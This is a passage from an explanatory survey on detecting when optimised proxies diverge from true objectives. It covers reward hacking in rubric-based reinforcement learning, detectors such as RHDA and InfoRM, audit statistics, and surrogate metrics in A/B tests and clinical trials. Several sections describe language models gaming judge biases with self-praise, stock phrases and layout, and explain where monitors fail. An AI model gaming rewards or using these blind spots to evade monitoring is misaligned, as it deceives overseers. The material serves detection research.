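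Any threshold for the onset of divergence is partly arbitrary. Suppose the share of gamed answers rises steadily from 10% at step 200 to 60% at step 300. A 20% threshold puts the onset at step 220 and a 50% threshold puts it at step 280, and both thresholds are reasonable. If the same rise took only ten steps, the two onsets would be six steps apart. Designers can apply a range of sensible thresholds and report the interval between the earliest and latest onsets. When that interval is wide, it makes little sense to penalise a detector for missing one exact step.

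The onset may also come before the turning point, because a shortcut can spread while the true objective is still rising.

### Scoring delays, missed onsets and false alarms

If the interval runs from step 200 to step 240, an alarm at step 230 has no error, an alarm at step 260 is 20 steps late, and one at step 150 is 50 steps early. A late alarm wastes some training, while an early one may lead a developer to stop a run that was still going well. A benchmark should therefore report late and early errors separately instead of adding them up.

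Leaving missed onsets out of the average delay makes a poor detector look good. Suppose a detector finds three onsets with delays of 10, 20 and 30 steps and misses a fourth, after which training continues for 400 steps. Its mean delay over the three onsets it found is 20 steps. Counting the missed onset as a delay of 400 steps raises the mean to 115.

False alarms have to be measured on clean runs, and a false-alarm rate is meaningful only with a stated run length. A detector with a 0.2% chance of a false alarm at each step will raise a false alarm in 18% of 100-step runs but in 63% of 500-step runs.

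If the detector is meant for live use, the test should also replay each run in order and show the detector only data up to the current step, because the start of a shortcut is much easier to identify once the shortcut dominates the model's behaviour.

### Injecting a known bias into the judge

In practice, nobody knows exactly when divergence starts, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where the starting point can be calculated. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, the rubric. This extends training to tasks such as medical advice, where no script can check the answer, but the policy may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the task well.

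Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One gives the clean score, based on the rubric. The other looks for a single feature unrelated to quality and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

A medical answer with a clean score of 0.6 would therefore earn 1.1 if it also praised itself. The clean score is the gold standard. To check it, two authors scored answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

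The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained on either an instruction-following dataset called VerInstruct or a medical one called HealthBench. Each run had one of four biases, in favour of particular words, a friendly closing tone, self-praise or a fixed layout. Six of the eight runs led to gaming, but the model did not learn to exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the layout bias on HealthBench.

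### How the reference onsets were calculated

The reference onset depends on two signals, both averaged over five neighbouring steps. The first is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score. Because the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, this gap is half the share of answers that received it, so a gap of 0.10 means one answer in five received the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut according to fixed text-matching rules.

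The onset is the first step at which the gap and the share both reach their thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 candidate onsets. They took the most common candidate as the reference and the range of all 12 as the interval.

The intervals differ greatly in width. In the HealthBench run that favoured particular words, the shortcut spread from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 steps, and the interval is 91 to 95. In the VerInstruct run that favoured a fixed layout, the shortcut took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30%, and the interval is 301 to 443. These intervals show only how much the choice of thresholds matters. They are not confidence intervals and don't include variation between repeats of the same run.

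The rule doesn't require the clean score to fall, so it identifies when the shortcut spreads, not when it causes harm. In the six runs, the clean score levelled off or declined after the onset, but the final damage varied. On a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias. The three gamed runs all ended below the clean run, at 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1, but only the last fell below the starting model, which the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues requires. On VerInstruct, all three gamed runs ended below the starting model on a test of instruction following.

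### What the detectors received and how they did

The study's main detector is RHDA, a language model agent with tools for reading answers, counting phrases, running calculations and tracking hypotheses. It received each answer with its training step, prompt, rubric and total score, but not the clean score, the bonus or the markers used to calculate the reference onset.

The agent typically started by comparing early and late answers. If a new pattern appeared in the late ones, such as ending with "feel free to ask", the agent measured how common it was at several steps in between, then searched the steps where it was rising. In a development run with a different model, the agent didn't narrow the range this way and compared mainly the first and last steps. It correctly reported gaming but dated the onset to step 631, the last step, when the reference onset was step 116.

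Wang and colleagues compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that received the same files, and with a fixed monitor. The fixed monitor is a language model that reads three answers and the reasoning behind them at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset (interval) | RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code, Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
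| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 470 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 121 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 151 | 169 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | 450 | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | 110 | missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | 90 | missed |
| Total distance from onset | | 120 | 198 | 274 | 217 (three runs) |
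| Total distance from interval | | 11 | 80 | 224 | 172 (three runs) |

The fixed monitor's total of 217 leaves out three missed runs, which is the only reason it looks better than the 274 for Claude Code with Opus. The monitor's design explains much of its weakness. In a run of 631 steps, it reads about one step in 42, and if a fifth of the answers contain the shortcut, a sample of three will miss it about half the time. It also judges each step separately, so it can't detect a change in style. Its results varied widely across repeats, with a standard deviation of roughly 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA. A version that also received the scores did no better.

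Distance from the interval is a fairer measure than distance from the reference onset. In five of the six runs, the reference onset is the first step of the interval, so a detector that flags divergence midway through a slow transition is scored as late. RHDA's estimate of step 383 on the layout run accounts for 82 of its 120 steps of error, even though it lies well within the interval.

RHDA and Claude Code both use Qwen3.5-plus in the table, so comparing them shows how much RHDA's special tools and procedure contribute. RHDA's total distance from the onset is 78 steps smaller, but on the VerInstruct run with favoured words alone it is 88 steps closer. Without that run, Claude Code would be slightly closer overall, at 94 steps against RHDA's 104. By distance from the interval, RHDA would still lead without that run, but only by 10 steps, at 11 against Claude Code's 21.

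RHDA cost about five cents per training run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. However, every detector analysed the runs after they had finished. RHDA placed one onset at step 482 when it was actually at step 478, but it could use evidence from later in the run. The four-step difference therefore doesn't measure how soon RHDA would have raised an alarm during training, which remains unknown.

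### What six runs can establish

The six runs show that a detector can sometimes use answers and scores alone to identify the step at which divergence began. Guessing the same step for every run would give a total error of at least 964 steps. The worst agent's total error was 420 steps, so even that agent extracted information from the records.

Six runs are too few to establish how reliable the detectors are. RHDA found all six onsets, but a detector that misses 39% of onsets would still find all six one time in twenty. Six runs are also too few to rank similar detectors. If two detectors were equally good, one would beat the other on at least five of the six runs 22% of the time.

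The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, because it covers only the gamed runs. The two runs in which the model didn't learn the shortcut could have served as controls. Two runs are far too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a detector that raised an alarm on both would have been easy to rule out.

The exact step numbers are weaker evidence of when particular biases emerge than they appear, because the main experiment had only one run for each combination of dataset and bias. Deng and colleagues trained a model ten times with each of eight combinations of starting model, data order and training settings. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 23.5%. The onset also depends on the size of the injected bonus. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, it moved from step 133 to 91 to 70 as the bonus grew from 0.3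 to 0.5 to 1.0.

On both datasets, the model exploited a bias earlier if the favoured feature already tended to occur in good answers during the first 60 steps. With three exploited biases per dataset, a perfect ordering on both would occur by chance only one time in 36, but more runs are still needed to test the explanation.

Injected biases are probably easier to detect than natural ones. Each run has one bias, and its effects are visible in the text, whereas a real judge may have several biases that overlap with real quality. A detector that fails on these runs is therefore unlikely to work on harder ones, but success on them doesn't show that it can detect natural biases.

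### Auditing the true objective every N steps

A developer who can measure the true objective now and then doesn't have to rely on a detector. Suppose an audit takes place every N steps and its labels arrive L steps later. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere between two audits, the next audit comes N/2 steps later on average, so the mean delay is at least

N/2 + L.

If audits run every 100 steps and their labels take 20 steps to arrive, the first labels that could reveal divergence arrive an average of 70 steps after it starts. Pausing training until the labels arrive would remove the 20-step delay but leave machines idle.

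The delay is longer if an audit can miss the fall. If each audit independently detects the fall with probability p, misses add N(1 − p)/p steps on average. With N = 100 and p = 80%, this adds 25 steps and brings the mean delay to 95 steps.

The probability of detection depends on the number of labels. Let δ be the fall that the audit should detect and σ the standard deviation of the scores. To compare a current checkpoint with an earlier one on two independent samples, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detection, the auditor needs

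n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

labels for each checkpoint. With δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, n is about 392. Detecting a fall half as large would take four times as many.

Much of the variation in scores comes from some prompts being harder than others. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the auditor can measure the change on each prompt, which cancels out this part of the variation. If the two scores on a prompt have correlation ρ, the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. It falls from 392 per checkpoint to about 79 at ρ = 0.8, and to about 196 at ρ = 0.5. The auditor can estimate ρ from two early audits on the same prompts before choosing the sample size.

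A small set of prompts can still miss the problem. If a new failure affects 1% of prompts, a set of 79 has a 45% chance of containing no affected prompts. The developer also has to keep the audit prompts out of training.

Knowing roughly when gaming tends to start would help developers schedule the audits. Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, predicts this before a run begins. For each training prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or some other result. It is fitted to earlier runs to estimate how a reward for one answer changes these probabilities on all prompts. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe.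 A developer could audit more often around the predicted onset, but should still do some audits at other times, because the simulator has only been tested on coding tasks with two known loopholes.

### Correcting for repeated looks

Each additional audit raises the chance of a false alarm. In a two-sided test at 5% significance, half of the chance findings are apparent rises, so an auditor who acts only on falls has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm per audit. Over ten independent audits of a clean run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22%.

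The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of planned audits. With ten audits, each must meet a 0.5% level, and the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detection rises from 79 to about 133.

This changes how a developer should spend a fixed budget. Suppose there are 790 labels for the current checkpoints over 1,000 steps, labels arrive at once, and the true objective drops suddenly by 0.1. Treating errors in different audits as independent, and assuming that training continues until an audit detects the fall, the results are:

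| Audits | Labels per audit | Mean delay, uncorrected | False alarms in a clean run, uncorrected | Mean delay, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 158 | 104 steps | 12% | 118 steps |
| 10 | 79 | 75 steps | 22% | 149 steps |
| 20 | about 40 | 73 steps | 40% | 308 steps |

With the correction, five large audits detect divergence fastest, because a small audit alone rarely produces strong enough evidence. Frequent small audits seem best without the correction, but part of their speed comes from a high rate of false alarms.

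Sequential tests make small audits more useful by combining their evidence while controlling the false-alarm rate. In a group sequential design, the auditor fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and divides the significance level unevenly among them. The early looks usually require very strong evidence, so the last look requires little more evidence than a single test would.

Other sequential tests let the auditor look after every label. One keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each label, the auditor multiplies the score by the probability of that result if the objective has fallen by 0.1, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the score's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however often the auditor looks.

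If the objective has fallen, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

δ²/(2 × variance of the change per prompt).

With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 2 × 0.5² × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so the growth is 0.05 per label. At that rate, it takes roughly 74 labels to reach the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7. This is close to the 79 labels needed for one fixed audit, but allows any number of looks.

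A long clean period weakens this test, because the score's logarithm then falls by 0.05 per label. After 100 clean labels, bringing the score back to 1 would take about 100 labels of real decline. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. However, it limits only the average frequency of false alarms, not the chance of ever raising one. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 labels apart on average, and detecting the decline takes about 140 labels.

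These calculations assume that every label adds new evidence. If the auditor compares each checkpoint with the same 79 baseline scores, and those scores are high by chance, every later checkpoint looks worse and the test counts the same chance result as new evidence each time. The auditor can avoid this by drawing new prompts for each audit and having both the baseline model and the current model answer them. This doubles the labels per audit to 158, still far fewer than the 784 needed for two independent samples. Using the best earlier audit as the baseline is worse, because its high score is partly due to chance.

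### Disagreement among reward models

Between audits, developers can look for signs of gaming without collecting true labels. For example, they can score the answers with several reward models or judges and track how much the scores disagree. If a policy learns to exploit a quirk of one judge, that judge's scores will rise while the others' don't.

The idea builds on work that uses several models to limit the damage from gaming. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such ensembles in the kind of set-up introduced by Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model in place of human judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically what disagreement can reveal. In a simple version of their model, a judge's error has a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own. For J judges whose own errors are independent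 and have equal variance,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second line. Suppose four judges score an answer whose true quality is 5. If they give it 4, 5, 5 and 10, the spread is a warning. If all four give it 8, they agree, but the average is off by 3. The same four scores would be correct for an answer of quality 8, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that only outside evidence of quality, or further assumptions, can reveal a shared error.

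Judges often seem to share errors. In one test, a panel of four judges was worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The panel may be worth somewhat more than these figures suggest, because the test measured errors against another imperfect model, and noise in that model looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

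Averaging several judges still helped a little. On 120 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each, five judges together chose a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. These results come from a weak model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt. They also concern choosing answers, so they don't show that disagreement rises when gaming begins. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving that found a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

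Rising disagreement among the members of a panel is a reason to investigate, but steady agreement is weak evidence that the proxy still tracks the true objective, because the members may share errors. A panel is more informative if its members have different training data and base models, which makes shared errors less likely.

### Shifts in internal representations

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers before it calculates a score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for gaming in these numbers. Their reward model, InfoRM, learns to compress each answer, keeping what helps predict human preference and discarding the rest, such as incidental features of style.

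They record the compressed representations of answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and then measure how far each later answer lies from that group. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where s is the new answer's representation, μ is the average of the earlier ones and Σ describes their spread. For example, suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that is 0.5 away from the average on the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while one that is 0.5 away on the second has a distance of 5, which is very unusual.

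If the earlier representations follow a normal distribution, the squared distance has a known distribution, and a developer can flag an answer when a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The warning signal is a rise in the share of flagged answers above the roughly 1% that ordinary answers should produce. Among 1,000 ordinary answers, about 10 would be flagged, with a standard deviation of about 3. A count of 13 would therefore mean little, but 25 would be a clear sign of change.

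Miao and colleagues compared answers from four language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. On all three datasets in their main analysis, the gamed answers lay far outside the group of answers from before training, while the trained models' normal answers stayed close to it. They report the same pattern on a wider set of 15 datasets. The pattern did not appear in the representations of an ordinary reward model, so the compression seems to be essential.

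GPT-4 labelled answers as gamed based on common patterns such as excessive caution or repetition. The results therefore show that InfoRM's outliers match GPT-4's labels, but this match may not extend to subtler forms of gaming. A clear separation in a trained model also doesn't show how early the share of outliers begins to rise. Measuring that would require runs with reference onsets, such as those in CHERRL.

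A large distance may also come from a real improvement, as with the detectors in Polynomaly. Normal answers stayed close to the original group in these experiments, but much better answers might move away from it.

Both signals are most useful for deciding when to run an extra audit. A false alarm then wastes a few dozen or a few hundred labels instead of ending the run. Regular audits are still necessary, because a shared error may cause no disagreement and a familiar-looking shortcut may produce no outliers.

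### Using a detector as a training signal

A good detector can also be used in training, for instance by subtracting its score from the reward. Miao and colleagues do something similar by adding a penalty for distant representations to the training objective. In their comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge, models trained with this penalty usually beat models trained with InfoRM alone.

A detector whose score affects training becomes a second proxy and can lose accuracy, as the word-based detector did in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. For example, once training has directly penalised outliers, a low share of them is no longer independent evidence of honest behaviour.

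Designers therefore also need to test the detector's resilience. They vary the size of the penalty, which serves as the optimisation strength, and compare the detector's results with the gold standard at each level.

Weaker uses of a detector also count as optimisation. A developer who trains 20 models and releases the one with the lowest suspicion score has applied best-of-20 selection to the detector. Choosing a checkpoint or a training recipe by its predicted onset is also selection on the detector. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to pick four promising orderings of the training prompts, then tested them in real runs. Gaming began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Without the real runs, they would have known only that SimHack predicted good results for the orderings it was used to pick.

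## When the true outcome takes months: online products and clinical trials

Regular audits help only if each audit can measure the true objective within days or weeks. Nobody can measure that soon, on any budget, whether a viewer will still use a site next year or whether a patient will live longer. However, online companies and drug makers have completed many randomised experiments, and each one provides a short-term effect on a proxy and a later effect on the outcome. These pairs of effects can serve as a benchmark. A proxy scores well if decisions based only on the short-term effects would usually have been right.

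Online companies run A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a changed version of the product while the rest keep the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, too short to show the outcomes the platforms care about most.

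Suppose a video site has five completed experiments that tracked users for a year:

| Change | Daily watch time after two weeks | Share of users still active after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | +3 minutes | +1.5 points |
| Faster loading | +1 minute | +0.5 points |
| Automatic playback | +5 minutes | −0.5 points |
| Fewer clickbait titles | −2 minutes | +1.0 point |
| More adverts | −4 minutes | −2.0 points |

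A team that launched every change that raised watch time would have decided correctly in three cases out of five. A team that launched everything would also have been right three times. But if the effects are additive, launching by watch time gains 1.5 points and launching everything gains 0.5, while perfect foresight gains 3. A benchmark should therefore report the total gain as well as the share of correct decisions.

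### Correlation across users and across treatments

A proxy can correlate strongly with the outcome among users even if raising the proxy does nothing for the outcome. Companies may still choose proxies by this correlation because they have records of millions of users but few long experiments.

Suppose half of a site's users have a lot of free time. They watch 60 minutes of video a day, and 80% of them are still active a year later. The other half watch 20 minutes a day, and 40% are still active a year later. Across users, each extra minute a day is associated with one more percentage point of retention. The site then introduces automatic playback, which adds five minutes to everyone's day without giving anyone more free time or a better reason to return. The correlation across users predicts a gain of five points, but the true gain is zero.

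*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes of this kind lead to overestimates of long-term effects. Statistical controls may not remove this bias. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at the radio service Pandora, in which estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with extensive controls.

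### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one forecast of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two datasets. An experimental one records who got the treatment and the short-term measures S, but not the long-term outcome Y. An observational one records S and Y, but not the treatment. Both can include background characteristics X. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the observational data among people with given values of S and X:

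index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The analyst calculates the index for everyone in a randomised experiment, and then estimates the long-term effect as

average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group.

This works under three assumptions. Treatment assignment must be as good as random, given X. The relation between S and Y must be the same in both datasets (*comparability*). And the treatment must affect Y only through the short-term measures, so that once S and X are known, knowing who was treated gives no further information about Y (*surrogacy*).

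For example, suppose each extra minute of daily watch time among a site's past users is associated with 0.1 more active days per month a year later, and each extra weekly visit with one more active day. A new recommender adds 6 minutes a day and 0.3 visits a week, so the index predicts a gain of 6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9 active days per month. But it also shows more misleading videos. Users gradually lose trust in the site, which reduces their activity by 1.5 days a month by the end of the year. The true effect is a loss of 0.6 days a month.

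The treatment affects the outcome partly through trust, which neither short-term measure captures. A survey might have revealed this. If the recommender lowers trust by 0.5 survey points, each point corresponds to three active days, and trust is unrelated to the other two measures among past users, then adding trust to the index gives 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, which is correct. Athey and colleagues recommend using several measures for this reason. In their example, judging a clickbait advert by clicks alone would overrate it, and adding time spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

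Without the survey, the site's owners could not have discovered the mistake from their two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications in such data. An analyst can test them only where someone has waited to measure the outcome.

### Tests on completed trials

Athey and colleagues ran such a test with a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that had 36 quarters of employment data on its participants. In Riverside, with 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other places and treated Riverside's later results as unknown.

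With six quarters of data, the index estimated an average effect of 6.1 points over nine years. Extending the average effect from those six quarters would have given 11.7, which was too high because the programme's effect faded. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which makes it easier to forecast, but the index also did well on the remaining 30. Its estimate implies an average effect of about 5.0 points in those quarters, compared with an actual 5.3.

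The result still depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Comparability also failed a check using the later data, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than others with the same short-term results. The estimate may have been good anyway because an error that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out.

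Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, had less success with nine trials of development programmes, such as cash grants and deworming, with outcomes up to 20 years later. The index underestimated the effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, compared with a mean true effect of 0.105. They suggest that the indices missed some of the paths by which the programmes helped. An unmeasured path can therefore cause underestimates as well as overestimates. They also found larger underestimates where the measured effect was larger, but chance errors in the measured effects would produce that pattern even if the index were unbiased.

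### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

A company may not need an accurate estimate of a change's effect to decide correctly whether to launch it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested the index by this standard at Netflix. Their data cover 1,098 test arms (versions of the product compared with a control) from 200 experiments on personalisation. The index used 14 daily values of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues compared the statistical conclusions from the index with those from the full 63 days.

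They report that the conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that never reported an effect would have agreed on the roughly 79% of arms whose 63-day results were not significant. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of arms, a difference of 7.5 points, so agreement can't have been above 92.5% if all the figures cover the same arms.

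The results for launch decisions are more informative. For every 100 arms with a significant gain at 63 days, the index would have launched 65 of them and about 17 other arms, none of which had a significant loss at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are probably still worthwhile. Making up for the missed launches would take about 50% more tests, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the changes in the extra tests would be as good as those already tested.

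The task was easier than forecasting a year ahead because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and because 63 days may be too short for some harms to appear. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that switched off several quality terms in the ranking of posts, including one against clickbait. The affected users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

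Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare and expected them mainly with changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. However, Sigerson and colleagues note that there is little systematic public evidence. Teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long experiments that remain are not a random sample.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

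Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests of a recommender system to choose a proxy at Google. They define *proxy quality* as the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term metric:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects),

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, because noise variance falls as the number of users grows.

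Suppose a satisfaction survey has r = 0.9 but is noisy, with a variance ratio of 8, while watch time has r = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.5. Their qualities are 0.9/3 = 0.30 and 0.5/√1.5 = 0.41, so watch time is the better choice. With eight times as many users, the survey's quality rises to 0.64 and watch time's rises only to 0.49.

Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three short-term metrics, with weights that depend on the experiment's size, and tested the combination on experiments they had not used to fit the weights. In the table, sensitivity is the share of experiments in which a metric shows a significant effect. The proxy score is the number of cases in which the proxy and the long-term metric both move significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they move in opposite directions, rescaled.

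| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Older combination with fixed weights | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Metric 2 shows an effect most often but has a low score, so sensitivity alone is a poor guide. The score also has a weakness, because Metric 1 ties with the older combination even though Metric 1 shows an effect only a third as often. The new combination's lead of 0.055 is small for a test of this size.

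*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares rules for deciding which changes to launch at Netflix. It estimates the total gain in the long-term metric that each rule would have produced across 123 past A/B tests, chosen because they resembled the future tests that the proxy was meant to inform. A new proxy did better than the old one. Netflix adopted it and has since computed it for 257 tests.

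### Noise that both measurements share

These benchmarks usually measure the proxy and the outcome on the same users. If the treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic people, both watch time and retention will look better, whatever the treatment does. Across experiments,

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors.

Suppose the true effects on a proxy and an outcome are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.6, about the level that Tripuraneni and colleagues observed for many of their metrics. The measured effects then have a covariance of 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 2.4 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 each, so their correlation is 0.48, and a worthless proxy appears to track the outcome moderately well. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by reshuffling the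 treatment labels at random, so that no real effects exist. The metrics will still appear to move together.

Analysts can estimate the shared error and subtract it, or split each experiment's users at random and measure the proxy on one half and the outcome on the other. Splitting makes the errors independent but leaves fewer users for each measurement.

Subtracting the error covariance improves the estimate of how closely two metrics are related, but may make it harder to tell which proxy is best. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando. In one worked example, two proxies have true covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the outcome, and error covariances of 1.0 and 0.4, so the measured values are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the exact error covariances shrinks the gap to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having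 few experiments stays the same. Ranking the proxies as reliably as before would then take 16 times as many experiments.

In Zalando's archive, proxies with more shared error also tended to track the outcome better. Provenzano measured this on split samples and found a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on the archive, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the strongest correction and 85.4% for a mild correction that adjusted only for the proxy's own noise.

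Correlation across users was therefore a useful hint at Zalando, although it can't show that raising a proxy raises the outcome. Other archives may differ. Zalando's was very noisy, with only about 10% of the variation in measured long-term effects coming from true effects. Results on held-out real experiments followed the simulated pattern, but no single difference between methods was statistically significant.

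### The best of many experiments

Even a good proxy overestimates the winner of a large search, because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for luck, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a company tests 100 changes whose true effects on the proxy have a standard deviation of 1, and measures each with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The best measured effect will average about 3.5, but that change's true effect will average only about 1.8. If each unit of true proxy effect goes with half a unit of long-term benefit, the benefit will average about 0.9.

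Measuring the outcome on the same users still overstates the winner's benefit. If the outcome's error is the same size as the proxy's and has a correlation of 0.6 with it, the benefit will appear to be about 1.9 instead of 0.9. Provenzano's data show a similar inflation. The uncorrected method's average reward was 0.562 when the same customers determined both the choice of changes and the measured payoff, compared with 0.249 when separate customers did. A company can avoid this inflation by repeating the winning test on new users.

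### Clinical surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer. A clinical trial's true endpoint may be survival, and a surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement that replaces it, such as tumour size. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. The main condition, often called Prentice's criterion, is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect:

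risk of death given surrogate and treatment = risk of death given surrogate.

Athey and colleagues adopted this condition as their surrogacy assumption.

A single trial can rarely establish that a surrogate accounts for a treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Suppose a trial with 1,000 patients per group finds death rates of 20% without a drug and 16% with it. After adjustment for the surrogate, one point of the four-point difference remains, with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 4.4 points. The interval includes both 0 and 4, so the surrogate might account for all of the effect or none of it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice. Hidden common causes of the surrogate and the outcome are another difficulty, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical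 methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, and a surrogate can meet the criteria without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome.

*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* says that Marc Buyse and colleagues turned to validation across trials partly because single trials have too little statistical power. In this approach, each trial is one data point, with an effect on the surrogate and an effect on the true endpoint, much like each test in the archives of A/B tests. The approach also separates the association among patients from the association among trials.

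Suppose that across a dozen cancer trials, each month of delay in tumour growth is associated with half a month of extra survival, and that predictions for a new trial have a 95% margin of plus or minus one month. A drug that delays growth by one month then has a predicted survival benefit between −0.5 and 1.5 months, which is inconclusive. A drug would have to delay growth by more than two months for the surrogate alone to be good evidence of longer survival.

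The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known warning against relying on associations among patients. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. CAST tested whether suppressing them saved lives. The investigators first gave patients the drugs, then randomised only those whose irregular beats declined, so the drugs had already improved the surrogate in every patient randomised.

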